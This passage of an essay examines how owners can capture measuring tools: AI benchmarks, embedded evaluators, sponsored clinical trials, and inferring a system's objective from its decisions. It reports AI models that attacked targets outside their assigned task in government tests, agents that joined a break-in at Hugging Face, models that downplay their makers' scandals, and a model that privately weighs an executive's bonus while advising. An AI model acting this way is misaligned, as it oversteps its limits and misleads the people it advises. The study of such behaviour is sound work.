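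That example comes from a single interview, and Wei and colleagues report that most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. At the time, no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The choice of measures matters more now that European law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

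### When a company loses a good score

In February 2026 OpenAI discredited SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark that it had helped to create and that made its models look good. Companies would be unlikely to do this if they simply controlled the tests. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would have inflated their scores. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

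Those 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faults affect at least 16% of the whole. A perfect programmer might have scored no more than about 84%. OpenAI gave up a familiar advertising figure and admitted that part of the industry's progress on the benchmark came from memorization. However, a benchmark no longer helps to sell a new model once the best models all have similar scores near the top. The audit also concentrated on problems that models had failed, while checks that wrongly accept bad solutions would mostly be among the problems that models had passed, just as the railway managers would have found the errors in their favor among the good figures.

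Independent test-makers can also publish results that a company would rather leave out. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026 it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for the model. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes back its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

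OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which fits only the higher score, 99.9%. The foundation considers the lower score fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness. But someone who buys Astra together with OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one. Both scores can be accurate, but readers need to know which harness produced each. OpenAI could choose which score to advertise, but it couldn't stop the foundation from publishing the other.

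### Auditors inside the companies

Outside evaluators also test for dangers, which often requires access that only the developer can give. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published test results for an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Taxpayers fund the institute and it published an unflattering result, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the model before release.

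The non-profit evaluator METR has been in a similar position. In August 2026 it published its own investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before, and reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure on its findings, but METR still needs companies to give it access for future work.

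Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but do their testing inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, the two companies and four others signed an accord at the White House that provides for an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court.

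Embedded evaluators could see things that no leaderboard records, such as the 26 versions a company tested and did not publish. But both promises are voluntary, so the company decides whom to admit and can later change its mind. If it also pays the evaluators, they will be in much the same position as the rating agencies that depended on fees from bond issuers. A fixed fee would stop a company from paying more for a better report, but an evaluator might still soften its findings to get next year's contract.

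Independent evaluators have tried to set their own terms. Dave and colleagues mention minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025, which cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. A levy on all developers could fund the evaluations, and a public body could assign the evaluators so that no company chose its own. Evaluators would still have to keep some things confidential, such as instructions for building a weapon or the questions in a secret test. A company could use this confidentiality to hide a bad result unless the contract let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval. They could then at least tell the public if the company had refused them access.

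## How can capture be detected in a measuring tool?

An evaluator who works inside a company may see results that the company chose not to publish. Most people who suspect that a measure has been captured have only the published figures, some idea of who gains from them, and perhaps a way to take a second measurement.

Circumstantial evidence often makes capture plausible but rarely proves it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, imagine neighbours who hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before someone murders the father. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument. Carpenter and Moss think writers on regulation often conclude that capture has occurred from similar evidence, such as a commissioner voting the industry's way and later taking a job there.

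### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges regulatory capture to establish three things, and each has a counterpart for measuring tools.

| For a regulator | For a measuring tool |
|---|---|
| Say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong | Say what the target quantity is, and how we would know if the tool missed it |
| Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's | Show that the results miss the target quantity in the owner's favour |
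| Show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it | Show that the owner's control caused an appreciable part of the error |

Stating the target quantity is usually easier than stating the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. A measure often comes with a comparable document, such as a contract or an advertisement, that describes its intended use.

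It takes more work to show that the errors favour the owner. Some measures change over time, like the French rent bushel that grew by a third, and a critic can compare them with their earlier values. But the railway left out cancelled trains from the start, so there was no earlier figure that included them, and a critic needs a separate measurement for comparison.

The working definition leaves out intent. Carpenter and Moss require it because an industry can gain from a rule by accident, through an official's mistake, or because the rule is good for everyone. They accept that they may miss some real cases, but they consider false accusations far more common. A definition without intent has to rely on causal evidence to avoid false accusations, because every measure benefits somebody. Testing cars on top speed rather than fuel economy favours some cars over others, whoever writes the test.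 Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every policy redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

Evidence of intent can also mislead. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that let the Interstate Commerce Commission supervise the railroads. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. His letter shows only what a man with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have repeatedly quoted it as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss think the best American case of capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, but they find even that proof incomplete.

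They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. The distinction is also useful for measures. If every railway's punctuality figure is five points too high, passengers can still tell which railway is the most punctual, so the figures are worth correcting and keeping. The tar readings were arguably worse than no readings for smokers who switched brands when they would otherwise have quit.

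### Comparing two gaps

Suppose a company that sells translation software writes a test and publishes scores for its own products and its rivals'. An independent laboratory then tests the same products.

| | House test | Independent test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's products | 83 | 75 | 8 |
| Rivals' products | 73 | 72 | 1 |

The house test is a point more generous to the rivals, perhaps because its questions are slightly easier. If easier questions also account for one of the eight points on the company's own products, seven remain to explain:

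(83 − 75) − (73 − 72) = 7

The laboratory's test doesn't have to be perfect. If it scores every product five points too harshly, both gaps include those five points, and subtracting one gap from the other removes them. The comparison between Standard & Poor's and Moody's worked similarly, since both agencies had rated the same bonds.

A difference of seven points still has several possible innocent explanations:

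- **Chance.** If each gap has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 2 points, the difference between them has one of about 2.8. Luck alone would then produce a difference of seven points or more, in either direction, a little over 1% of the time. If each standard error is 4 points, it would happen more than 20% of the time.
- **Versions.** The laboratory may have tested an older release of the company's software.
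- **Set-up.** The company's engineers know how to get the best out of their own product, and may have run the others on their default settings.
- **Laboratory error.** The laboratory may have set up the company's product badly.
- **Shared priorities.** The company may sincerely believe that legal translation matters most, and so have built both its product and its test around legal documents.

The laboratory can check most of these by retesting the same versions and letting each maker set up its own product. Suppose the company also reruns the house test with its rivals' engineers setting up their own products, and the seven points fall to three. Set-up then explains the other four. The company may have meant no harm, but its control over set-up produced those four points in its own favour. If buyers took the original scores as a fair comparison, those four points meet the working definition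 of capture.

Shared priorities are harder to rule out. If most customers translate contracts, the house test may be the better measure. To check, the laboratory would have to find out what customers translate and give each kind of document a matching share of the questions. The method can also miss capture. If the laboratory copies its questions from the house test, both tests will favour the company and the gap will disappear.

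### Comparing sponsored and independent studies

Medical researchers have spent decades looking for a funding effect, in which sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do. Medicine suits this work because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, as Sismondo notes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool.

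Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues that Sismondo relied on, gives separate figures for what trials found and what their authors concluded. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's benefits looked favourable | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
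| The overall conclusion was favourable | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The product's harms looked favourable | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 out of 100 independent trials found a benefit, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. The figure for harms is inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a much lower rate to a much higher one. Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that matched their results, so some of the bias probably comes from how the results are written up. Cochrane rates the evidence on benefits as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

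In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compares psychiatric trials that tested the same combination of drugs under different sponsors. She finds that a drug looks substantially more effective when its own manufacturer pays for the trial. Because the trials tested the same drugs, the difference can't be explained simply by companies testing more promising ones.

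ScienceBlog describes one such pair, the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. This pair is weak evidence on its own, because a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would occur by chance about one time in eight. Oostrom's result is based on many such comparisons. The dose, the length of the trial and the patients' age and symptoms explained little of the difference.

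Publication bias mattered more. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the maker of one runs 20 trials comparing them, of which its drug wins ten and loses ten. If the company publishes all ten wins and only two of the losses, its drug wins 83% of the published trials. An inspector could examine all 12 and find nothing wrong, which may be why standard checks of trial quality didn't explain the tilt that Cochrane found.

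Finding the missing results requires a record that the sponsor can't edit later. The James Lind Library's history of research on sponsorship bias describes a study that compared 274 trial plans submitted to a Danish ethics committee with the later reports. Whether the researchers reported an outcome was related to whether it was statistically significant. The researchers denied suppressing data despite clear evidence that they had. Two papers in 2008 used the US drug regulator's reports on the trials that companies had submitted. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record a trial before running it, may reduce the bias. A similar register of every benchmark run could show how many versions of a model a company tried.

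The funding effect does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, five of which found a significant link with sponsorship and six of which did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials had positive conclusions, compared with seven of the 11 that declared other funding. The ratio of those two rates is 1.26, which is not far from Cochrane's figures, but 11 independent trials are too few to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

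Sometimes there are hardly any independent trials to compare with industry-funded ones. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The difference suggests that more industry control goes with more favourable results. Both groups received industry money, so the figures do not show what independent researchers would have found.

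Research on AI also has this problem. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that researchers who study language software increasingly depend on companies for data and computing power. A university team might declare no funding but run all its experiments on free credits from the company whose model it is testing, which makes its paper hard to classify.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares citations of AI papers with different funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. This is evidence that industry-funded papers are influential, but not that funding biased their findings, because a highly cited paper can still report results that are unfavorable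 to its funder.

Even a proper count of favourable findings could miss part of the influence. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that a company can benefit from funding honest researchers by choosing those whose questions suit it. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing undesirable posts. These studies may be sound, but they examine what users do with a post, not why the platform showed it to them. A funding-effect study could avoid this problem by choosing one question that both industry-funded and independent teams have tried to answer, such as whether ranked feeds make people more hostile, but it would still miss any question that no one had the money or data to study.

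### Auditing the design

A critic who can't repeat a measurement may still be able to examine the tool's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. If a test claims to measure reasoning, an auditor can check whether its questions cover different kinds of reasoning, whether its scores agree with those from other reasoning tests, and whether a model can lose marks for something irrelevant, such as putting a correct answer in the wrong format.

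*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only about 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models, and many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition. These are serious weaknesses, but they don't obviously favour anyone, because a vague test of harmlessness may mismeasure every company's model equally.

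An auditor can check whether a tool's flaws suggest capture or only bad design by fixing them and seeing whose score changes. Suppose an owner's model answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and a rival's answers 74. The auditor finds that 20 questions are faulty. The owner's model got 18 of those right and the rival's got 12, so each got 62 of the 80 sound questions right, and the owner's whole lead came from the faulty ones. If the lead had stayed the same or grown without them, the flaws would have been a reason to distrust the benchmark but not to suspect its owner.

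Many measures depend less on faulty questions than on assumptions. Sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions to see how much the result changes. The railway's punctuality figure, for example, rests on two choices:

| | Cancelled trains included | Cancelled trains left out |
|---|---|---|
| On time means within five minutes | 80% | 84% |
| On time means within ten minutes | 90% | 95% |

Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed in 2013, adds questions about where the assumptions came from and who gains from them. *The Challenge of Quantification* (Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues, 2023), which Saltelli co-wrote, recommends it for mathematical models, particularly those that inform policy. In the railway's case, both choices raise the figure, and the company published the highest of the four.

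Two choices that both favour the railway company are weak evidence of capture, because coin tosses would produce the same result a quarter of the time. Ten independent choices in its favour would be much stronger evidence, since the odds of that happening by chance are about one in a thousand. But real choices are seldom independent. A company that adopts a standard counting method gets all of its assumptions at once, and it may have adopted the method only because other railways use it. An auditor would have to find out whether the company considered other methods and why it rejected them.

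The order in which decisions were made can also reveal capture. Di Fiore and colleagues describe Robert Salais's work on employment policy. In his account, governments trying to raise the employment rate emptied "employment" of much of its meaning, so the rate concealed how insecure many jobs were. Salais objects that officials choose such measures to confirm that a policy has worked. Minutes showing that a government chose its definition after seeing how each version would change the rate would be much better evidence of capture than the definition alone.

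Owners can make an audit harder by changing what they say a model is for. Di Fiore and colleagues mention "chameleon models", whose makers present them as guides to policy but call them purely theoretical when critics object. Auditors can prepare for this by recording how an owner promotes a model before anyone challenges it. If the owner keeps the software secret, outsiders may have to work out its rules from its behaviour. Di Fiore and colleagues mention organised events where programmers try to do this together.

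### Searching documents for influence

Design audits and repeated measurements can show that a tool favours its owner, but the reason may appear only in letters, minutes and emails. Researchers can read these systematically by listing the ways a company might exert influence and marking every passage that fits one.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) does this for the AI industry's influence on regulation. It lists 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two people separately read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. After discussing their disagreements, the team counted 249 instances. The paper uses "epistemic capture" for the industry's influence on academic research and the media, which is broader than the working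 definition.

The most common mechanisms were in the group on knowledge and public debate, such as playing down risks, followed by disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws. The team also noted the arguments people used to justify the industry's conduct. The most frequent, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these mechanisms changed a law. The figure of 249 also depends heavily on which articles they read. They collected 25 themselves and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage of three periods around international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Companies presumably did not lobby less in the Reuters periods. News agencies report what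 is new or public, which excludes routine meetings with officials.

Applying the labels also took a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same ones in 44, and none of the same ones in 35. Discussion removed simple mistakes and clarified some definitions, but a different team might have settled on a different total. The study had no comparison group either. Readers with the same list might find nearly as many instances in a hundred articles about farming, because farmers also lobby and complain about red tape.

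Some of the 27 mechanisms are also compatible with good policy. A company can lobby for a rule because the rule is sensible. In a study of American transport rules, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture where an industry took a disproportionate part in the process, consistently got its way, and seemed to pull officials in a different direction than other political actors did. Philip Wallach objects in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the same pattern would appear if business had won the argument legitimately.

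Drafts of a measuring tool's rules are better evidence of capture than news reports. Suppose a committee's first draft counts cancelled trains as late. The railway writes to object, and the final version leaves them out. If the railway's letter pointed out a real error, the committee can explain it and outsiders can check. The change is much more suspicious if the letter only complained that the figure would look bad. But the best documents are often private, as the tobacco companies' papers and the rating analysts' emails were for years.

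### False positives

Capture may be uncommon even where it is easy to suspect. Suppose owners have captured ten of 100 measures, and a screening method correctly flags eight of them but also flags nine of the 90 sound ones. The method is right about 89 of the 100 measures, yet more than half of the 17 it flags are sound. A single suspicious result is therefore a reason to try a second method whose mistakes have different causes.

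Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's volume describes a well-known accusation of capture that later research contradicted. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture, in which existing broadcasters kept out competitors. The leading account relied heavily on a single source, *Radio Broadcast*. Moss and Jonathan Decker looked at a wider range of records and found that engineers worried about interference, manufacturers worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs wanted to keep their frequencies. Broadcasters disagreed with one another, and some were among the strongest supporters of expansion.

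Even proven misconduct may not have changed the result. Officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took excessive gifts from the industry, and there was outright bribery. Christopher Carrigan argues, however, that the agency favoured energy production because the public broadly wanted it to. Similarly, an inspector who accepts a holiday from a railway should be dismissed, but someone still has to recount the trains before concluding that the punctuality figure is wrong.

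In his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2014) gives a more general reason for caution, which is that the interests of an industry and the public sometimes coincide. A railway with an excellent record would want an accurate punctuality figure as much as its passengers would.

Wallach thinks people like the charge of capture partly because it ends arguments. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain what is wrong with its policy, and can dismiss the policy's defenders as tools of special interests. This seems true of much public debate. Critics of a measure can avoid this problem by publishing the figure they think is correct and how they calculated it. The measure's owner then has something specific to answer, and readers can see whether the two figures differ by one point or 15.

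### Who checks the detector?

People who look for capture also produce evidence that others rely on, so somebody may try to control them too. Di Fiore and colleagues warn that whoever has the most money can buy the most evidence and spread it most efficiently. For example, a company could commission five friendly audits for every independent one. It could also influence auditors without paying them. In a chapter that Wallach discusses, the economist Luigi Zingales argues that business has captured much of economics because economists hope for corporate work, such as board seats, and need data that only companies hold. Wallach finds the argument overstated, but an AI evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a similar conflict of interest.

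Critics of industry have interests as well. Birhane and colleagues, whose laboratory receives grants from several foundations, urge policymakers to treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency. Researchers who start from that view may read an ambiguous article as evidence of capture. The Cochrane reviewers had all written some of the earlier reviews or studies they covered, and one had been an expert witness for people seeking to sue over the risks of testosterone products. They declared these interests, which don't make their figures wrong. But we should ask whether they could have reached the opposite conclusion, as we would ask about a company's auditor.

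Researchers can make their own bias less likely to affect the result. A laboratory can hide manufacturers' names from the staff who score their products, and people who code documents can replace company names with letters before they start. Researchers can also publish their rules for what counts as capture before they see the data. Birhane and colleagues published their list of mechanisms and instructions for readers, so a sceptical team could apply both to the same articles.

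Another safeguard is to test the detector on cases with known answers. An outsider could take 20 reliable sets of punctuality records, alter ten in the railway's favour and ask the detector to pick out the altered ones. A detector who flags all 20 is too suspicious, and one who flags none would not help passengers. The test works only if neither the railway nor its critics choose the outsider.

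## Can a system's real objective be inferred from what it does?

Companies rarely publish the exact objective of an AI system, and even an honest description may leave something out. But outsiders can often see what the system decides, and a decision that helps one person and harms another is evidence about whose gains the objective gives more weight. With enough such decisions, an investigator can try to infer the objective that would make them the best choices.

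### From decisions back to welfare weights

Kasy and Abebe show how to calculate the welfare weights that would justify a given policy. These implied weights reveal whose welfare the owner's decisions prioritize, which predictive parity does not.

Suppose a college runs a training course. Each place costs c, and a place is worth b(x) on average to applicants with features x. If the college maximises weighted benefits minus costs, its decisions put limits on ω(x), the weight it gives to those applicants:

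Admits them all: ω(x) > c / b(x)

Rejects them all: ω(x) < c / b(x)

Suppose a place costs £1,000 and is worth £2,000 to a typical young applicant but only £500 to a typical older one. If the college admits only the older applicants, their weight must be above 2 and the weight of the young must be below 0.5. The college acts as though a pound of benefit to an older applicant counts more than four times as much as a pound of benefit to a young one. If it admits everybody, we learn much less, because a weight of 3 for every applicant would justify that decision, and so would many unequal weights.

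Kasy and Abebe describe implied weights as one measure of people's "effective social power". That seems too strong as a general reading, because a children's hospital gives children a very high weight even though they have no say in how it runs. The weights show whom a decision favours, but finding out who arranged it takes other evidence.

### What an aid programme's choices implied

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) works backwards in this way from the decisions of PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. The payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on factors such as income, housing and language. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether a group ranks high because the money would help it more or because the programme favoured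 it.

To separate the two, Björkegren and colleagues first needed to know how much each kind of household gained. They could estimate this because officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start the programme in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. The payments raised household consumption by about 16% on average and slightly reduced the number of days that young children were ill, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others.

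The next step was to find the values that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households with both young and school-age children. The model assumes that the programme valued paying a household at

ΔS = w(x) · (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + b₃Δv₃ + a)

The three Δv terms are the predicted effects on the household's consumption, schooling and child health, and each b is the value the programme places on the corresponding effect. The constant a is the value of handing over the money, whatever it achieves. The welfare weight w(x) depends on the household's income and size, and on the age, education and indigenous status of its head. A computer then searches for the w, b and a that make the actual ranking most likely.

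The score ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones. But once Björkegren and colleagues accounted for how much more these households gained, the implied weight on them was about 17% lower than on other households. The programme's implied weights were higher for poorer, larger and less educated households.

Official documents stressed health and education, but these accounted for less than 1% of the programme's implied value. About 45% came from consumption and 55% from the payment itself. The small share for health and education is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. Because parents partly decide how to spend the money, the model captures only how far the programme valued health and education differently from parents. Its estimates for both are also imprecise.

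Implied weights can be compared with what the public wants. In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents how such a programme should set its priorities. The typical respondent gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and gave children's health more weight than the programme seemed to. The poverty score the government introduced in 2003 came closer to the weight residents gave indigenous households, but gave less extra weight to the poor.

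The researchers also used the model to work out what rankings different values would produce. If the programme's weights on different households had stayed the same but school attendance had been the only outcome that counted, richer households would have ranked first. Someone who saw only that ranking would probably have concluded that the officials preferred the rich.

The result for indigenous households depends on technical choices. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), used a different statistical method and a smaller sample, and put the implied weight 11.7% lower. In the later version, the weight becomes slightly positive if each extra peso of consumption is assumed to count equally for all households, instead of counting less for richer ones. So there is good evidence that the programme did not specially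 favour indigenous households, but much weaker evidence that it disfavoured them.

The method also needs some characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but not how much weight the programme gives it. Björkegren and colleagues used characteristics such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did favour households for these characteristics, an analyst using the model could wrongly conclude that they valued whatever those households gained most.

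A more basic difficulty is that the officials set their priorities before anyone had measured the programme's effects. They had designed the score to identify poor households and may have assumed everyone would gain about equally. In that case they would have believed they were favouring indigenous households, whatever weight their policy implied. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to recover values consistent with the policy. They suggest officials who dislike the implied values could use the results to correct the policy.

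An investigator could in principle study a social network's ranking in the same way. The hard part would be estimating how much each user benefits from each kind of post. Platforms can run randomised experiments on their users to find out, but outsiders rarely have the results.

### Selfish or mistaken?

An official's mistaken belief can look like a preference, and the same is true of an AI system's mistaken prediction. Suppose an assistant recommends hotels, and its owner earns a commission on bookings:

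| | Value to the user | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 10 | 1 |
| Hotel B | 4 | 3 |

The assistant recommends B. Give the user's gain a weight of 1 and the owner's gain a weight of ω. If the assistant knows the figures in the table and maximises the weighted sum, then

4 + 3ω ≥ 10 + ω

so ω is at least 3. The owner's gain counts at least three times as much as the user's.

With equal weights, the assistant should have recommended A, which has a total of 11 against 7 for B, if it knew that A was worth 10 to the user. But if it wrongly predicted a value of 6 or less, A's total would be at most 7, and B would look at least as good. So an assistant that favors its owner and one that misjudges hotels both recommend B, and the owner collects the same commission.

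The simplest way to tell them apart is to look at the assistant's predictions. If its records show that it expected A to be worth 10 to the user, a bad forecast can't explain the recommendation. A second task sometimes gives similar evidence. Maier and colleagues, for example, asked models for a table to check whether the models could compare sponsored flights fairly.

Without predictions, an investigator can change the stakes. Changing only the owner's payoff isn't always enough. If the commission on B falls so that B is worth 1 to the owner, the selfish assistant (with a weight of 3) switches to A, but so does a mistaken one that predicts 6, because it also gave the commission some weight. It helps to change the user's payoff too. Suppose a discount makes A worth 3 more to the user, while a higher commission makes B worth 5 to the owner:

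| | Total for A | Total for B | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: predicts correctly, owner's weight is 3 | 13 + 3 × 1 = 16 | 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 | B |
| Mistaken: underrates A by 4, equal weights | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | A |

The two assistants now behave differently, but only because the mistaken one knows what the discount is worth. Suppose instead that the mistaken assistant valued every benefit to the user at a third of its true value. With equal weights, it would make the same choices as the selfish assistant, whatever the stakes.

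### Why more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They were worried about an AI system that tries to learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics also applies when people watch an AI system. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes. If π is everything the agent would do in every situation, then any pair that satisfies

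p(R) = π

is a possible explanation. For any goal whatever, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour. The assistant that recommends B may want to enrich its owner and be good at it. It may want to help users and be hopeless at it. It may even want to ruin its owner and get every decision backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response when many fit the same behavior, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the agent has no goals and acts from fixed habit, or that its only goal is to do whatever it does. The explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated. It also has a rival of about the same length, in which the agent has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them,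 since reversing both the goals and how the agent pursues them takes little extra code.

Unlike the first part of the argument, this part depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, and nobody has settled what that means. Watching the agent in more situations wouldn't help either, since the proof already assumes we know what it would do in all of them.

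People infer each other's goals from behavior every day, and they often agree. If a chess player leaves her queen undefended, we assume she made a mistake, not that she wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people want and the mistakes they make, and that an AI system would need them too.

An AI system is in some ways easier to investigate than a person. The owner may have records of the training objective or of the system's predictions, which provide evidence beyond the system's choices. An investigator can also run the system thousands of times while varying one detail. These tests can show whether the owner's stake changes the result, though by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument they can't reveal the whole objective.

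For epistemic capture, it often matters more whether the owner's interests change a system's answers than what the system's real objective is. If a company offers hotel recommendations as advice to travellers, a higher commission should not change which hotel comes first. If it does, travellers are not getting the advice they were promised, whether we blame the system's goals or its forecasts. Testing for this requires only a reason to think that the answer should stay the same, while an independent remeasurement requires a better answer to compare with the owner's.

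### Changing only the owner's stake

On a live booking service, an investigator could open test accounts and ask for the same hotel on the same dates. But an outsider can't set the commission, so they would have to find similar hotels that pay different commissions, or wait until a hotel starts or stops paying, much as researchers used the year when Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers. Either way, they would need to know how much each hotel pays, which the company may keep secret.

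A language model is easier to test directly, because the researcher writes the whole prompt. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models respond to bad news about their own makers and about other companies. A model would score 1 if it were always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to other companies, and −1 if it did the reverse. The main finding, given in the paper's subtitle, is that some systems "differentially downplay their creators' controversies". One company's scandals may really be milder than another's, so it is important to compare several companies' models on the same stories. If every model plays down a story, the scandal may be minor.

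In one test, Betley and colleagues varied the company tagged in a social media post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The post tagged one of six AI companies or none, and they asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimate when the tag was OpenAI, while Google's Gemini gave a lower estimate for Google than for the other companies. The untagged version shows whether a model is raising its estimate for one company or lowering it for the others.

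This kind of test can show either that a model is biased or that it isn't, but only for the kind of question it covers. A model that ignores company names in a forecast might still favour its maker when someone asks which chatbot to buy.

The person with a stake may also be the one instructing the model. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) includes a test in which a model advises a company on whether to continue a research programme. Projected income is $9.77 million, and the chief executive gets a bonus if it reaches $9.8 million. Ending the programme would save $75,000, enough to reach the target. In one example, the model did this calculation in its reasoning, which the recipient would not see. It also made an ordinary business case for stopping, because the $525,000 already spent was gone and the money saved would earn more elsewhere.

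That case might be sound, and a cautious adviser might recommend stopping the programme whoever benefited. The researchers therefore compared different beneficiaries. If a model recommends stopping the programme more often when the chief executive would get the bonus, caution alone can't explain the difference. But the researchers add that this doesn't show what happened inside the model. Models sometimes openly mention the bonus as a business reason, so the model may not have been hiding a conflict of interest it had recognised.

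Researchers can also miss a bias by testing the wrong part of a system. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks a few questions before recommending a product. Suppose a buyer cares most about a laptop's battery life and a little about its weight, and the sponsored laptop is light but runs down quickly. If the assistant asks only about weight, the buyer truthfully says that lighter is better, and the assistant recommends the sponsored laptop. The part that makes the recommendation has followed the buyer's answers faithfully and may have no information about who the sponsor is.

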